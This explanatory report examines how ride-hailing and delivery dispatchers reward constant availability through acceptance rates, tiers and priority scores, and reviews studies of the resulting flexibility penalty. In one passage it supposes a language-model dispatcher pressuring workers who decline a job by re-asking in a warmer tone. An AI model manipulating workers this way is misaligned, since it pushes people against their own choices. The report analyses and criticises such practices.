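# Rewarding constant availability in algorithmic work allocation, and what it means for AI dispatchers

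## How software hands out work and keeps score

Algorithmic work allocation is the use of software to decide which person is offered which job, a decision that supervisors or radio dispatchers used to make. Ride-hailing and food delivery depend on it. Companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash sign up drivers and couriers as independent contractors and let them open and close the app as they like. Software handles most of the rest, including who is offered a job, in what order, and what happens if they decline. This kind of work is now common in the United States. Wu's *The New Architecture of Control* cites a Federal Reserve report for 2024 in which 9% of people had earned income from short-term tasks such as ridesharing and food delivery.

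A *dispatcher* is the system that decides who gets which offer, and in what order. Many dispatchers favour people who are nearly always available. An *availability reward* is any extra work, pay or standing that a person gets for declining less, being online longer or answering faster. A *flexibility penalty* is lower hourly earnings for the same work because a person works fewer or different hours. An availability reward can easily produce a flexibility penalty. If offers go first to couriers who work sixty hours a week, a courier who works twelve waits longer between deliveries, and so earns less per hour online for the same kind of delivery.

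Researchers call the wider practice *algorithmic management*, the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks and monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. The term comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), which drew on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, as well as drivers' forums and company announcements. The paper matched three features of the apps to the work of a human manager. Trip assignment corresponds to deciding, the map of high-price areas to informing, and ratings and acceptance rates to evaluating. Dispatch is mainly a form of deciding, but evaluation feeds back into it.

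### One order, from the request to the door

*Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes how DoorDash's dispatcher, DeepRed, handles a customer's dinner order. The details will have changed since, but the outline is still a good guide.

The order arrives with a restaurant, an address and a time. DeepRed builds a list of possible offers by searching for nearby couriers who are free, or about to be, and for other orders the same person could carry. This requires knowing where the couriers are. Uber (2026) lists precise location among the data it collects, including while the app is open in the background, in a privacy notice for drivers and delivery people updated that August.

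A set of learned models then predicts, for each possible offer, when the food will be ready, how long the courier will take to drive, park, collect the bag and return to the vehicle, and how likely that courier is to accept. DoorDash says it uses the last estimate to send offers to couriers who will want them, so that the food arrives on time. A model of this kind may well learn from a courier's past refusals, though Weinstein does not list the inputs to DoorDash's model. In ride-hailing, according to Wu, the models that rank drivers do use historical acceptance behaviour. When a model does this, past declines can shape future offers even if nobody has written a rule about declines.

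DeepRed then scores every possible offer, weighing efficient use of couriers' time against speed for the customer and lowering the score for complicated routes whose timing is hard to predict. A mixed-integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, then chooses offers for the whole local market at once. Sometimes the best choice is to wait for a courier who will be free in a few minutes. DoorDash's *How do I get matched with offers?*, a current help page, lists further factors: the courier's ratings and rewards tier, past delivery outcomes, equipment, and stated preferences for certain kinds of delivery. DoorDash does not say how it weights them. In this report, a *priority score* is any number that moves a worker up or down the order in which offers go out, whatever the company calls it.

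The chosen courier now gets an *offer*, a job that the app shows to one worker, who has a short time to accept or decline it. DoorDash promises, in a policy posted on a Colorado state website, that the offer will show the pick-up and drop-off points, an estimate of the time and the minimum pay. The courier normally has 50 seconds to respond, according to DoorDash's *How to Accept an Offer*. In 2015, Uber drivers had only 15 seconds. One driver told Lee and colleagues that the map was zoomed in so far that drivers who didn't already know the area couldn't tell in that time whether they wanted to go there.

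If the courier is crossing a busy road when the timer runs out, the app records a decline, and DeepRed looks for someone else. A second courier accepts, collects the food and delivers it. By then the company may have recorded who received the offer and how they answered, where each courier was, when the food changed hands, how the delivery time compared with the original estimate, and perhaps the customer's rating. The delivery adds one to the second courier's 30-day and lifetime totals.

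Uber keeps trip, location and app-usage data for seven years in most cases, and its trip data include acceptance and cancellation rates. It also uses such data to train the models that match workers with jobs, so what workers accept and refuse this year becomes part of the training data for next year's dispatcher.

### Declining is not cancelling

To *decline* is to refuse an offer, or let it expire, before accepting it. A *cancellation* comes later, when a worker gives up a job after accepting it. DoorDash calls this unassigning. Much of the argument about availability rewards depends on keeping the two apart, and platforms keep separate scores for them:

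- acceptance rate = offers accepted ÷ offers received
- completion rate = jobs completed ÷ jobs accepted

Both usually cover a person's most recent 100. Instead of the second, Uber reports its inverse, a cancellation rate.

A courier can have a low acceptance rate and a high completion rate, or the reverse. One who declines 60 of every 100 offers and completes the rest has an acceptance rate of 40% and a completion rate of 100%. Another who accepts every offer but abandons 15 of every 100 jobs has rates of 100% and 85%. According to DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained*, couriers must keep a completion rate of at least 90%. There is no minimum acceptance rate, though a high one helps a courier qualify for rewards. So the second courier, not the first, risks *deactivation*, the suspension or closure of an account.

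It seems right to treat cancelling as more serious than declining. A decline breaks no promise, though it delays the dispatcher by up to 50 seconds and requires a second search. Someone who cancels has already accepted the job, and by then the customer may be following a named courier on a map and the food may be going cold. DoorDash's policy makes the same distinction. Couriers may decline any offer, but DoorDash treats acceptance as an agreement to complete the delivery, which they may break only occasionally and only before they pick up the goods.

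Uber is less careful with the distinction when it explains why the scores matter. Its *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*, posted for Mexico, gives almost word for word the same reason for discouraging declines and cancellations: "everything slows down", riders wait longer, and meals arrive late. It is odd to give one justification for two acts that differ so much in what the customer has been led to expect, though declines no doubt slow things down a little. A refusal also provides information, since a driver who turns down a pick-up fifteen minutes away may be correcting a bad match. Several of the drivers in the 2015 interviews declined for that reason.

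This distinction is not always clear. A worker who never saw an offer gets the same mark as one who declined it, although DoorDash couriers can pause the app to avoid this. Some cancellations are not the worker's fault, and both companies try to excuse those. If the app hides the destination until a worker accepts, some workers will presumably accept and then cancel once they see it, so what was really a decline will be recorded as a broken commitment.

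A decline also stays on record longer for part-time workers, because the rolling window drops it only after 100 further offers. At an assumed four offers an hour, that takes 25 hours online, which is half a week for someone who works fifty hours a week and two and a half weeks for someone who works ten. The 30-day order count runs on calendar time instead, so a two-week holiday lowers it even for a courier who has never refused a job.

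### What people choose when they choose their pace

Drivers in the study by Lee and colleagues named flexibility among the main advantages of the work. Some turned the app on for their daily commute. Others did chores at home until a request came in, or kept away from bars at night to avoid drunk passengers. *Chosen pace* covers a person's own choices about when to work, how much to work, which jobs to take and how fast to reply. A platform can leave one of these four choices alone while putting heavy pressure on another.

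Pay that varies by the hour influences when people work. Uber's surge pricing, for example, raises fares where and when demand is high. Bonus schemes also influence how much people work. *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking* (Zhang, 2024) describes Uber's Quests, which pay drivers a bonus for completing a set number of trips within a set period, such as Monday to Friday. Drivers who fall short typically get none of it, so the last few trips can be worth far more than their fares. The 30-day order count influences only how much people work.

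The acceptance rate reflects how selective a person is about which jobs to take. It falls whenever they turn one down, whatever the reason, so refusing a dangerous trip lowers it just as much as refusing a badly paid one. Turning down jobs doesn't affect the completion rate, which counts only jobs that someone has already agreed to do.

The countdown limits how long a worker has to reply to an offer. An expired offer counts as a decline, so replying too slowly lowers the acceptance rate just as rejecting the offer would. DoorDash's on-time rate, which some couriers see in the app, concerns delivery speed instead. A person could reasonably accept a deadline for delivering hot food but object to one for checking a phone.

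California's *Business and Professions Code section 7451* similarly has separate clauses for app-based drivers' hours and their acceptance of requests. Under the section, a company does not set drivers' dates, times or minimum hours, and does not make accepting any specific request a condition of access to the app. The other two clauses protect drivers' freedom to work for competitors and hold other jobs, and none of the four covers how quickly drivers reply.

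### Three kinds of dispatcher

The simplest dispatchers follow *fixed rules*. Uber's early dispatcher sent each request to the closest driver, who missed it if they didn't answer within 15 seconds, though even then drivers suspected that other factors came in. Fixed rules can also discipline workers, and anyone who can read such a rule can see exactly what it penalises. Wu describes a rule that shows workers fewer tasks if their acceptance rate falls below some percentage.

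An *optimiser or learned model* instead searches for the assignment that scores best on some objective, often using predictions learned from data. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates the change with two riders and two cars. Under the old rule, one rider waits 2 minutes and the other 9, for a total of 11. If the software holds the requests for a few seconds and matches them together, each rider waits 4 minutes, for a total of 8. This is an improvement overall, but one rider now waits twice as long. An optimiser will make this kind of trade every time, whether the person who loses out is a rider or a courier, unless its objective penalises doing so.

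Wu argues that whether software uses rules or a learned model hardly matters for the control of labour, because either can cut a worker's offers in much the same way. That is correct for couriers, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to remove a penalty. An engineer can delete a rule about acceptance rates, but if refusals help a learned model's predictions, the model may keep steering offers away from people who refuse, even with no such rule in the code.

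Workers can rarely tell which kind they are dealing with. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India. The workers received major decisions about orders and pay through an app but believed human teams made them. They found task allocation opaque and thought it favoured either people who worked longer hours or new joiners. The 16 interviews suggest that workers can see little of how tasks are allocated, but they cannot show how Indian platforms actually allocate them.

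The newest kind is a *language-model agent that writes to people*. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) assigns and schedules tasks, exchanges messages with workers, and estimates their skills and preferences from their replies. So far it has been tested in a simulated consulting firm, where conditions are very different from those of a busy night of delivery work. Unlike DeepRed's countdown, an agent like this can ask people how much work they want this week and take the answer into account. It can also pressure people who have declined a job by asking again in a warmer tone.

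An *AI dispatcher*, such as DeepRed, makes its choices using a learned model or a language-model agent and not only fixed rules.

### What constant availability buys

*Throughput* is the number or value of jobs completed in a given time, and better dispatch can raise it a lot. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, introduced a new dispatcher in 2019. *Meituan's Real Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms* (2025) reports that it cut average delivery time by 20.96% and the distance couriers travel per order by 23.77%, and saved about $0.23 billion a year. Customers gained, and couriers may have gained too, since they ride less for each order. But these gains came from better matching, so they don't show what a platform gets from rewarding people who never log off, which is harder to measure.

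Platforms probably benefit from rewarding constant availability, because a dispatcher with more people online and fewer refusals has more good matches to choose from. Zhang argues that short waits and low fares require a large pool of available, and therefore idle, drivers. *Idle time* is time spent online waiting for an offer. DoorDash tracks the share of couriers' online time in which they are active. If that share is 75%, a courier spends fifteen minutes of every hour waiting. Customers get faster deliveries because of this idle time, which is usually unpaid.

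Designers don't have to build software this way. *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* (Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of independent delivery platforms. Couriers state the areas they want, the weights they can carry and the orders they prefer, and each platform assigns jobs accordingly. One imagined courier tells a worker-owned cooperative about his bad shoulder, and it spares him heavy loads. He takes extra work from a second platform when his shoulder allows. The network is a proposal, and nobody knows how its delivery times would compare with Meituan's.

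Dispatchers in many fields besides delivery will soon have to choose whether to favour workers who are always available. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, describes how AI agents might hand tasks to other agents and to people. It uses ride-hailing and logistics platforms as the existing example of software delegating to humans, and says that current practice "does not take into account human welfare". An agent that learned to hand out work from those platforms' records would learn their practices along with their skill. When a dispatcher favours whoever is always available, what do customers and companies gain, who loses out, and should an AI do the same?

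## What declining a job costs a worker

A worker who declines an offer loses a little time waiting for the next one, which may be minutes away. That would happen under any dispatcher. The lasting losses come through the worker's acceptance rate, which companies have used to decide who stays on the app, who earns a bonus, who sees where a trip is going and, more recently, who gets the next offer.

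### How the rate moves

Uber and DoorDash both count declines over a window of 100 offers and treat an expired offer as a decline, but they exclude different offers. Under the US terms of Uber Pro, its rewards programme for drivers, Uber counts only exclusive requests, which go to one driver at a time, from the past three years (Uber, 2026). Trips on Trip Radar, where several drivers can request the same trip, don't count. DoorDash excludes offers that it excuses for reasons such as a store closure or a system fault, and couriers in some areas can see which offers were excused.

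Declining a job can lower a new driver's acceptance rate more than an established driver's. Uber calculates the rate once a driver has completed ten exclusive requests and, until the driver has received 100, divides by the number received so far rather than by 100. One decline in the first ten therefore leaves a rate of 90%, while an established driver loses at most one percentage point per decline.

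Suppose a courier has accepted 60 of the last 100 offers and needs a rate of 70% to qualify for a reward. Each new offer replaces the oldest of the 100, so accepting one raises the rate to 61% only if the oldest was a decline. If the 40 declines are spread evenly, four in ten new acceptances replace a decline, and the courier needs about 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 acceptances in a row. At half an hour per delivery, that means accepting every offer for more than twelve hours of work.

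Recovery also takes longest when the declines are recent, as they are for a courier who has just had a bad week of offers. If the ten oldest offers were all declines, ten acceptances would be enough. If the 40 declines are the most recent offers, the courier must first replace 60 old acceptances, and recovery takes 70 acceptances in total.

A courier's acceptance rate depends on the jobs offered as well as on willingness to work. Two couriers with the same standards will have different rates if one works near restaurants whose orders pay badly.

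### Uber's rules from 2015 to 2023

In the mid-2010s, Uber required drivers to accept 80% or 90% of ride requests, according to *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), which drew on nine months of following drivers' forums and interviews with seven drivers. Drivers could see neither the fare nor the destination before accepting, so they could not tell which trips would lose them money. A driver in Raleigh described driving for 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. In Savannah, a minimum fare of $5 left the driver with $3.20 at most, before fuel.

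Uber drivers who accepted too few requests faced "time outs" from the app, according to OnLabor's *Uber's Passenger Acceptance Rules*. Bonuses had stricter conditions. Rosenblat and Stark describe guarantees of, for example, $22 or $40 an hour, which typically required a driver to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour.

In April 2016, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, announced in *Growing and growing up* (2016) a settlement of two class actions by drivers in California and Massachusetts. Uber agreed to stop deactivating drivers for regularly declining trips, but said it might still log them out for a limited period. Kalanick asked drivers who weren't available to turn off the app. That is a fair request of drivers who can't work at all, but it doesn't help those who want to keep working and decline bad trips.

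Uber later began to reward drivers with information about trips. In Australia and New Zealand, Uber (2019) offered to show drivers in its higher tiers each trip's direction and duration if they kept an acceptance rate of at least 85%. On an undated page about Uber Pro rewards, Uber gives the same threshold and warns that drivers may lose these details immediately if they fall below it.

Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) announced a harsher version for California, where drivers would see fares and destinations only if they had accepted five of their last ten requests. Cancellations counted as declines. Uber's reason was that pick-up times had risen 56%, and it said the restriction had shortened them in tests. That may well be true, but the rule took the information away from the drivers who were using it most. Because only the last ten requests counted, they could at least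 regain it within a few trips.

By September 2023, Uber's slides *Driver access to the platform* (2023), hosted on a Minnesota state website, listed acceptance rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation.

### The rules in 2026

Both companies now rely mainly on tiers. In February, Uber launched a new version of Uber Pro with a lower acceptance requirement for Gold, the first tier above the basic Blue (Uber, 2026). The older version still applies in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon. Uber has also added the acceptance rate to the criteria for Uber Eats Pro, the equivalent program for couriers. DoorDash sets out its rules in *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* and, for most other parts of the United States, in *Overall Dasher Rating*.

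| Programme | Acceptance rate needed | What workers without a tier miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uber Pro, new version | Varies by city and tier | 5% more pay on most ordinary trips, a larger share of exclusive requests, priority when several drivers want the same Trip Radar trip |
| Uber Pro, older version | 75% to keep a tier, 60% in Denver | Various perks and, in some places, the direction and expected length of each trip |
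| DoorDash, New York City | 65% for Silver, 85% for Gold and Platinum | Priority for the highest-paying offers and earlier scheduling; from Gold upwards, a weekly bonus |
| DoorDash, most other US areas | No fixed minimum; the rate is one of six parts of a score | Priority on offers, with shorter average waits |

The six-part score is gentler than a fixed threshold because punctuality can make up for declines. A New York courier with an acceptance rate of exactly 85% can lose Gold through a single decline, however punctual they are. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* (2024) gave the weights for an early trial of a four-part score: 25 points for acceptance, 35 for completion, 30 for being on time and 10 for customer ratings. Platinum, the top tier, began at 75, so a courier with no acceptance points could reach it only with full marks for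 everything else. DoorDash has since added a quality rating and the 30-day order count, the second of which rewards working a lot.

In some areas, DoorDash runs a different programme with a separate minimum for each rating. Couriers there who fall below the minimum acceptance rate can keep delivering but lose all the rewards, according to DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program*.

Several of these rewards would be most useful to people who want to be selective. In New York, Gold couriers can block offers from one store, and Platinum couriers from three, without lowering their acceptance rate, but they must rarely decline offers to earn this option. Uber's Platinum drivers can decline trips while heading for a chosen destination without ending the session, though the declines still count against them.

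Uber and DoorDash present all this as rewards, and DoorDash repeats that couriers may decline any order. For priority, the difference between a reward and a penalty is mostly wording, because a city has only so many orders on a given evening and moving Platinum couriers forward in the queue moves everyone else back. Extra pay is less clear-cut, because whether 5% more for Gold drivers amounts to a cut for Blue drivers depends on what Uber would have paid everyone without the programme.

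### What it costs to keep a tier

Suppose only 50 of every 100 offers are worth accepting. To keep the tier at the 70% threshold, the courier must also take 20 that aren't. If each of those loses $3 after counting fuel and time, keeping the tier costs $60 per 100 offers. At New York's 85% threshold, the courier would have to take 35 bad jobs and lose $105.

If the tier's only reward were 5% more pay, the 70 accepted jobs would have to bring in more than $1,200 before the bonus, or about $17 each, to cover the $60. Most meal deliveries pay much less than that. Shorter waits might be worth more than the bonus, but the courier can only guess, because DoorDash promises Platinum couriers the shortest average waits without saying how much shorter they are.

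The threshold also makes declining a job riskier for some couriers than for others. A courier at exactly 70% could lose the tier by refusing one more offer, while a courier at 90% would keep it, so the same bad offer is harder to refuse at 70%.

### Does declining slow down the next offer?

The companies acknowledge one way that declining jobs can affect the offers a worker gets later. In most of the United States, DoorDash gives Platinum couriers priority on all offers, followed by Gold, then Silver, then everyone else. Uber sends drivers with a tier a higher proportion of exclusive requests. Smaller companies do something similar. Skipcart's *Understanding Your Driver Ratings* describes a window of 50 offers and says strong ratings can unlock priority access to deliveries. This is a change from 2019, when Uber told drivers in Australia and New Zealand that their acceptance rate had no effect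 on the trips they received, apart from the extra trip details.

Many workers suspect that the dispatcher holds back offers right after a decline, whatever the worker's tier. Dumesnil (2026), in *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, draws on several months of part-time food delivery that began in November 2024. Rejecting a low offer often meant waiting 15 to 20 minutes for another, and Dumesnil warns that offers may stop coming for couriers who decline too often.

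Long waits after a decline are weak evidence of punishment. A courier who accepts an offer spends the next half hour delivering it and never learns how soon another would have come, so couriers mostly notice long gaps after declining. Poor offers may also be most common on quiet evenings, when everyone waits. It is still reasonable to suspect punishment, because DoorDash's dispatcher predicts who will accept each offer.

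Drivers have little information about the consequences of declining a job. In *Rideshare Transparency*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the northeastern United States and had them mark up screenshots of the apps. The drivers lacked information they needed about task allocation, promotions, fares and routes. The paper proposes that regulators require companies to publish regular reports that include details of their algorithms' inputs and outputs.

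A companion paper looked for the same complaints on a much larger scale. Rao, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *QuaLLM*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to extract concerns about AI and platform decisions from two Reddit forums for Uber and Lyft drivers. The material ran from 2019 to 2022 and comprised 65,377 posts and 1,392,776 comments. The model produced 58,728 concerns and sorted them into themes:

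- transparency and explanation: 24,721 (42%)
- predictability and workers' control over their work: 12,728 (22%)
- safety and time: 6,144 (10.5%)
- fairness, including how the apps assign rides: 4,280 (7%)

The remaining 18.5% fell outside these themes. The extraction was rough. When two researchers checked a sample of 125 posts, only 55% of the concerns the model extracted matched their own list, though the model found 78% of the concerns on it. Many of the extracted concerns that didn't match were later placed in the leftover category. A bigger limitation here is that the themes are broad and the figures count concerns rather than drivers. The figures support the claim that drivers find these apps opaque, but they don't show how many drivers have lost offers by declining.

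### Accepting by default

Workers under such rules mostly accept the jobs they are offered. In *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance*, Tu, Khaloei and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 drivers in 2021 in the waiting area at Seattle's airport. Drivers said they had rejected an average of 5.9% of the previous week's requests, and 32% said they had rejected none. But they turned down 24% of the hypothetical requests in the survey.

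The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers built long pick-ups and poorly rated passengers into the hypothetical trips. But the gap is what one would expect if drivers accept some trips they would rather refuse, and their comments suggest the same. They mentioned time-outs of up to 15 minutes, falling ratings and the risk of deactivation. They also said they couldn't make a profit if they rejected a lot of trips, had only about five seconds to decide, and knew too little about each trip. Drivers who have five seconds and don't know the destination can't deliberate much, so accepting becomes a habit.

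A penalty can keep influencing workers after a company has renounced it. Drivers still feared deactivation five years after Kalanick's announcement, some perhaps because they had Lyft's rules in mind or knew of colleagues who had lost accounts for other reasons.

Tiers also influence which company people work for. In a survey of 210 drivers, Maffie (2024) found that as drivers rose through the Uber Pro tiers, they moved between 3.5 and 12 percentage points of their working time from Lyft to Uber. For someone who drives forty hours a week, that is roughly one and a half to five hours. From separate interviews with 40 Uber drivers, reported in the same paper, *Visible hands*, Maffie concluded that Uber's rewards work by withholding information from some drivers, distributing jobs unevenly, and shielding favoured drivers from low-value trips. Drivers who comply are partly protected when business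 is slow, which leaves the others to absorb more of the slump.

Part of this shift may reflect reverse causation, since Uber awards points for every trip and drivers who already prefer Uber will move up its tiers faster. But the mechanism is plausible, because a driver carrying a Lyft passenger with both apps open must either log out of Uber or let its requests expire, and each expired request lowers the driver's acceptance rate.

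Penalties can also drive people away. In *The Interplay of Earnings, Ratings, and Penalties on Sharing Platforms*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2020) analysed data from a Chinese delivery platform with more than 50 million active consumers. They used a two-stage Heckman model, which first estimates who chooses to work, then estimates how much they work, correcting for that choice. Without the correction, the results would describe only the workers whom penalties hadn't already put off. The study also used instrumental variables, outside influences that help to separate cause from correlation.

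Workers with higher past penalties went on to work less, but they responded more strongly to an increase in earnings. Better ratings and higher earnings each led people to work more, though each had less effect when combined with the other. These results concern penalties in general, so they bear only indirectly on declines. If they also apply to declines, a company that punishes refusals in order to keep people available may get fewer hours of work, and may have to pay more to get them back.

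### Declining together

In 2019 two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow, which asked couriers to refuse every order that paid less than $7. They believed that when someone declined an order, the dispatcher offered it to another courier for slightly more, perhaps $0.25. The courier who declines gets none of this increase, which goes to whoever accepts the order next.

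Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. One order arrives each minute and goes to a randomly chosen idle courier. It pays $4 at first, and each decline adds $0.25. Participants in the campaign hold out for $7, while everyone else accepts any price. An order therefore needs (7 − 4) ÷ 0.25 = 12 declines before a participant will take it. If *q* is the share of participants among the idle couriers, then

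chance that a participant gets the order = *q*¹³

The dispatcher has to pick a participant thirteen times in a row, twelve times to decline and once to accept. This happens for about a quarter of orders if nine in ten idle couriers are participants, but only about one in 8,000 if half are. The other couriers collect the increases, getting an average of about $5.14 for a $4 order when nine in ten idle couriers are participants.

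Sigg and colleagues proved that in this model the campaign always raises couriers' average earnings. Who gets the extra money depends on how many couriers there are. With half-hour deliveries and one order a minute, 30 couriers are just enough to handle all the work. At or below that number, a participant completes two orders an hour at $7 instead of $4, earning $6 an hour more than a non-participant, who gains nothing from the campaign. Above it, non-participants take some of the orders whose price participants have pushed up, and participants gain only if the surplus of couriers is small or most couriers have joined.

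The favourable case depends on the model's questionable assumption that a declined order can return to the courier who has just declined it. When couriers are scarce, only one is idle at a time, so that courier can refuse the same order twelve times and then accept it for $7. The campaigners themselves believed that the benefit went to someone else.

Since a surplus of couriers is common, Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants work in shifts, which would in effect give couriers more bargaining power by reducing how many compete at any hour. But shifts also reduce how many people are declining jobs at any hour, and in simulations they helped mainly large groups.

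The model also leaves out the acceptance rate. In it, a participant who declines twelve offers is just as likely as anyone else to receive the thirteenth. Under DoorDash's present rules, those twelve declines could lower the courier's acceptance rate by up to 12 points and drop them a tier, and couriers who had accepted the low-paying orders would then get priority. Joining such a campaign today would probably hurt a courier more than the model implies.

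## Priority for people who work long hours

A driver who accepts every offer can still earn less than others if the dispatcher also ranks people by the hours they work. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a ride-hailing company that ranks drivers this way and tells them it does. It is still a working paper, which Chen (2026) lists in a CV as under revision for a journal. A seminar notice (Peking University, 2025) gives the same headline results as the February 2024 version.

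### An old penalty in a new kind of work

Labour economists already knew of the flexibility penalty in ordinary jobs, where someone who works half the hours often earns less than half the pay. Chen and colleagues trace the idea through research on part-time wages and Claudia Goldin's 2014 work, which used it to explain the pay gap between men and women. Gig work seemed to avoid this penalty, because a trip pays the same whoever drives it. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) estimated that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from their work as they would have under less flexible arrangements.

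But a dispatcher that sends some drivers more trips per hour than others can bring the penalty back without changing a single fare.

### Platform X's score

Chen and colleagues call the company Platform X to keep its name confidential. It had more than 90% of the ride-hailing market in the city they studied. In 2018 it typically offered each request to drivers within three kilometres, and among them it gave priority to those with higher scores. Drivers earned points for the hours they spent carrying passengers, with extra points at midday (10 am to 4 pm) and at night (from 7 pm). The score was the sum of a driver's points over the previous thirty days, so a driver who had worked steady hours and then took ten days off would come back with about two-thirds of the old score.

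Platform X's app showed drivers the formula for earning points, their current score and how it compared with others in the city. One screen shows a score of 236.6, higher than 66% of drivers, with a note that a higher score brings higher priority. But drivers apparently couldn't see how many extra trips another ten points would bring.

### What favoured drivers earned

The city's transport bureau supplied records of every completed ride-hailing trip in December 2018. The main analysis covers 40,104 Platform X drivers and 4,182,318 driver-hours. In an average hour, a driver carried passengers for 31 minutes, spent 11 minutes reaching them and waited for 19. Average earnings were 50 CCY an hour, or about $8. (CCY is the paper's label for the local currency.)

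The records don't include the scores, so Chen and colleagues sorted drivers by their schedules. Drivers counted as favoured if they had worked at least two consecutive hours at midday or at night on at least 8 of the month's 21 weekdays. About 59% met this test. Favoured drivers worked an average of 159 hours that month, and the others worked 26. The paper calls the two groups "high-performing" and "low-performing", but these labels describe only the drivers' schedules, not how well they drive.

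Compared with other drivers working in the same hour and the same districts, favoured drivers:

- earned 3.85 CCY more per hour, or 8.2%
- received 7.1% more orders
- spent 10.5% less time waiting, a saving of about two minutes an hour
- had slightly fewer passengers cancel on them

When people worked seems to have mattered more than how long they worked. Chen and colleagues compared drivers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of monthly hours, who worked 27 and 172 hours, and found that their hourly pay differed by only 0.9%. Hourly pay differed by 6.4% between drivers at the 25th and 75th percentiles for the share of hours worked at midday or at night (55% and 72%). Both figures compare people driving in the same hour, so the 6.4% difference doesn't simply reflect better fares at night. The 0.9% difference is surprisingly small for a score that adds up points over a month. Perhaps extra points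 stop helping once a driver has enough of them.

### Could favoured drivers simply be better at the job?

People who drive full time may know where to wait, which trips to avoid and how to get through traffic. Chen and colleagues tested each of these explanations.

To account for location, the researchers compared drivers who were in the same one-kilometre square during the same quarter-hour. This barely changed the gap. They also checked whether favoured drivers were choosier, but those drivers cancelled 18% less often than the others. Favoured drivers drove 0.5% faster, but that could add at most 0.24 CCY an hour.

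The location and speed tests are convincing, but the test for choosiness covers only cancellations. If part-time drivers decline more offers before accepting one, they will wait longer between trips even under a neutral dispatcher. The three tests also do not rule out differences in experience or passenger ratings.

The study's measure of waiting time also has a problem. It counts a driver as working in any hour that includes at least ten minutes of work, and it treats the rest of that hour, apart from trips and pick-ups, as idle time. Someone who starts at 7:40 therefore appears to have waited since 7:00. This affects part-time drivers more, because the first and last hours of a shift make up a larger share of their working time. They averaged about five hours on the days they worked, compared with more than nine for favoured drivers.

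One of the paper's checks suggests this matters. Among drivers who had also been active in the previous hour, which excludes most first hours, the gap falls from 3.85 to 2.74 CCY (just under 6%). Last hours remain in that sample and may inflate the figure.

Chen and colleagues also tried to account for hidden differences between drivers by using changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' home towns as instrumental variables. Bad conditions at home might push people to move to the city and drive full time, but shouldn't affect which trips they get there. With full controls, this method gives a larger gap of 5.6 to 5.8 CCY. They suggest that part-time drivers choose their times and places more skillfully, which would hide some of the penalty in the simpler comparison.

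That is possible, but the method assumes that weather at home affects hourly pay only by changing people's schedules. Migrants may differ from local drivers in many other ways, such as how badly they need the money. The estimates also vary widely, reaching 9.8 CCY in one version without location controls.

As a further check, Chen and colleagues imputed a score for each driver from their trips and hours in the first three weeks of the month. Higher scores predicted higher hourly pay in the last week, and the average difference in score between the two groups implied an hourly pay gap of 3.72 CCY. This helps establish the order of events, since the work came before the pay. But the close match with 3.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the imputed scores come from the same schedules that define the two groups.

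Platform X almost certainly gave some drivers priority, since it notified them in the app. The size of the benefit is less certain, and 6% seems a safer estimate than 8.2%.

### Why promise priority instead of paying more?

If Platform X needed drivers at midday, it could have raised midday pay. Chen and colleagues use a two-period model to explain why a company might prefer to offer priority instead. In the easy period, drivers have no other use for their time and will work for any wage. In the hard period, they do, and each additional driver wants more money than the last.

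In the worked example, ten riders would travel if the ride were free, and one drops out for each unit added to the fare. Drivers get half the fare. In the easy period, the platform does best by charging 5, which gives five trips that pay drivers 2.50 each. More drivers want those trips than can get them.

The hard period is more difficult, because the *n*th driver will work only for a wage of *n*. Attracting more drivers means raising their pay, which means raising the fare, which puts off riders. The platform ends up with a fare of 6.67, a wage of 3.33 and 3.33 trips. (The model allows fractions of a trip.)

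If the platform promises the easy trips to drivers who also work the hard period, five drivers turn up, for less pay than before. The fifth driver values their time in the hard period at 5 and gets 2.50 for working it, but makes up the other 2.50 in the easy period. To attract the fifth driver through pay alone, the platform would have to offer a wage of 5. Since drivers get half the fare, the fare would then be 10, and nobody would ride.

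| | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fare in the hard period | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| Wage in the hard period | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| Trips in the hard period | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| Platform's profit, both periods | 23.61 | 25.00 |
| Drivers' surplus, both periods | 18.06 | 12.50 |
| Riders' surplus, both periods | 18.06 | 25.00 |

*Surplus* here means the gain from a deal over the next best option, such as a driver's pay minus the least they would have worked for. The platform gives up nothing by making the promise, because someone was going to get the easy trips anyway. Drivers lose surplus, especially those who want only easy hours, because the five who worked the hard period take all five easy trips. Platform X's score was milder, since part-time drivers still got work, but it puts the same kind of pressure on them.

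Riders do well in this example because the fare falls, but this result depends on how the platform sets fares. Chen and colleagues also solve a version with surge pricing, which they treat as charging each rider the most they would pay. Riders then gain nothing with or without priority. Adding priority raises the platform's profit from 48.67 to 56 and cuts drivers' surplus from 21.56 to 16.

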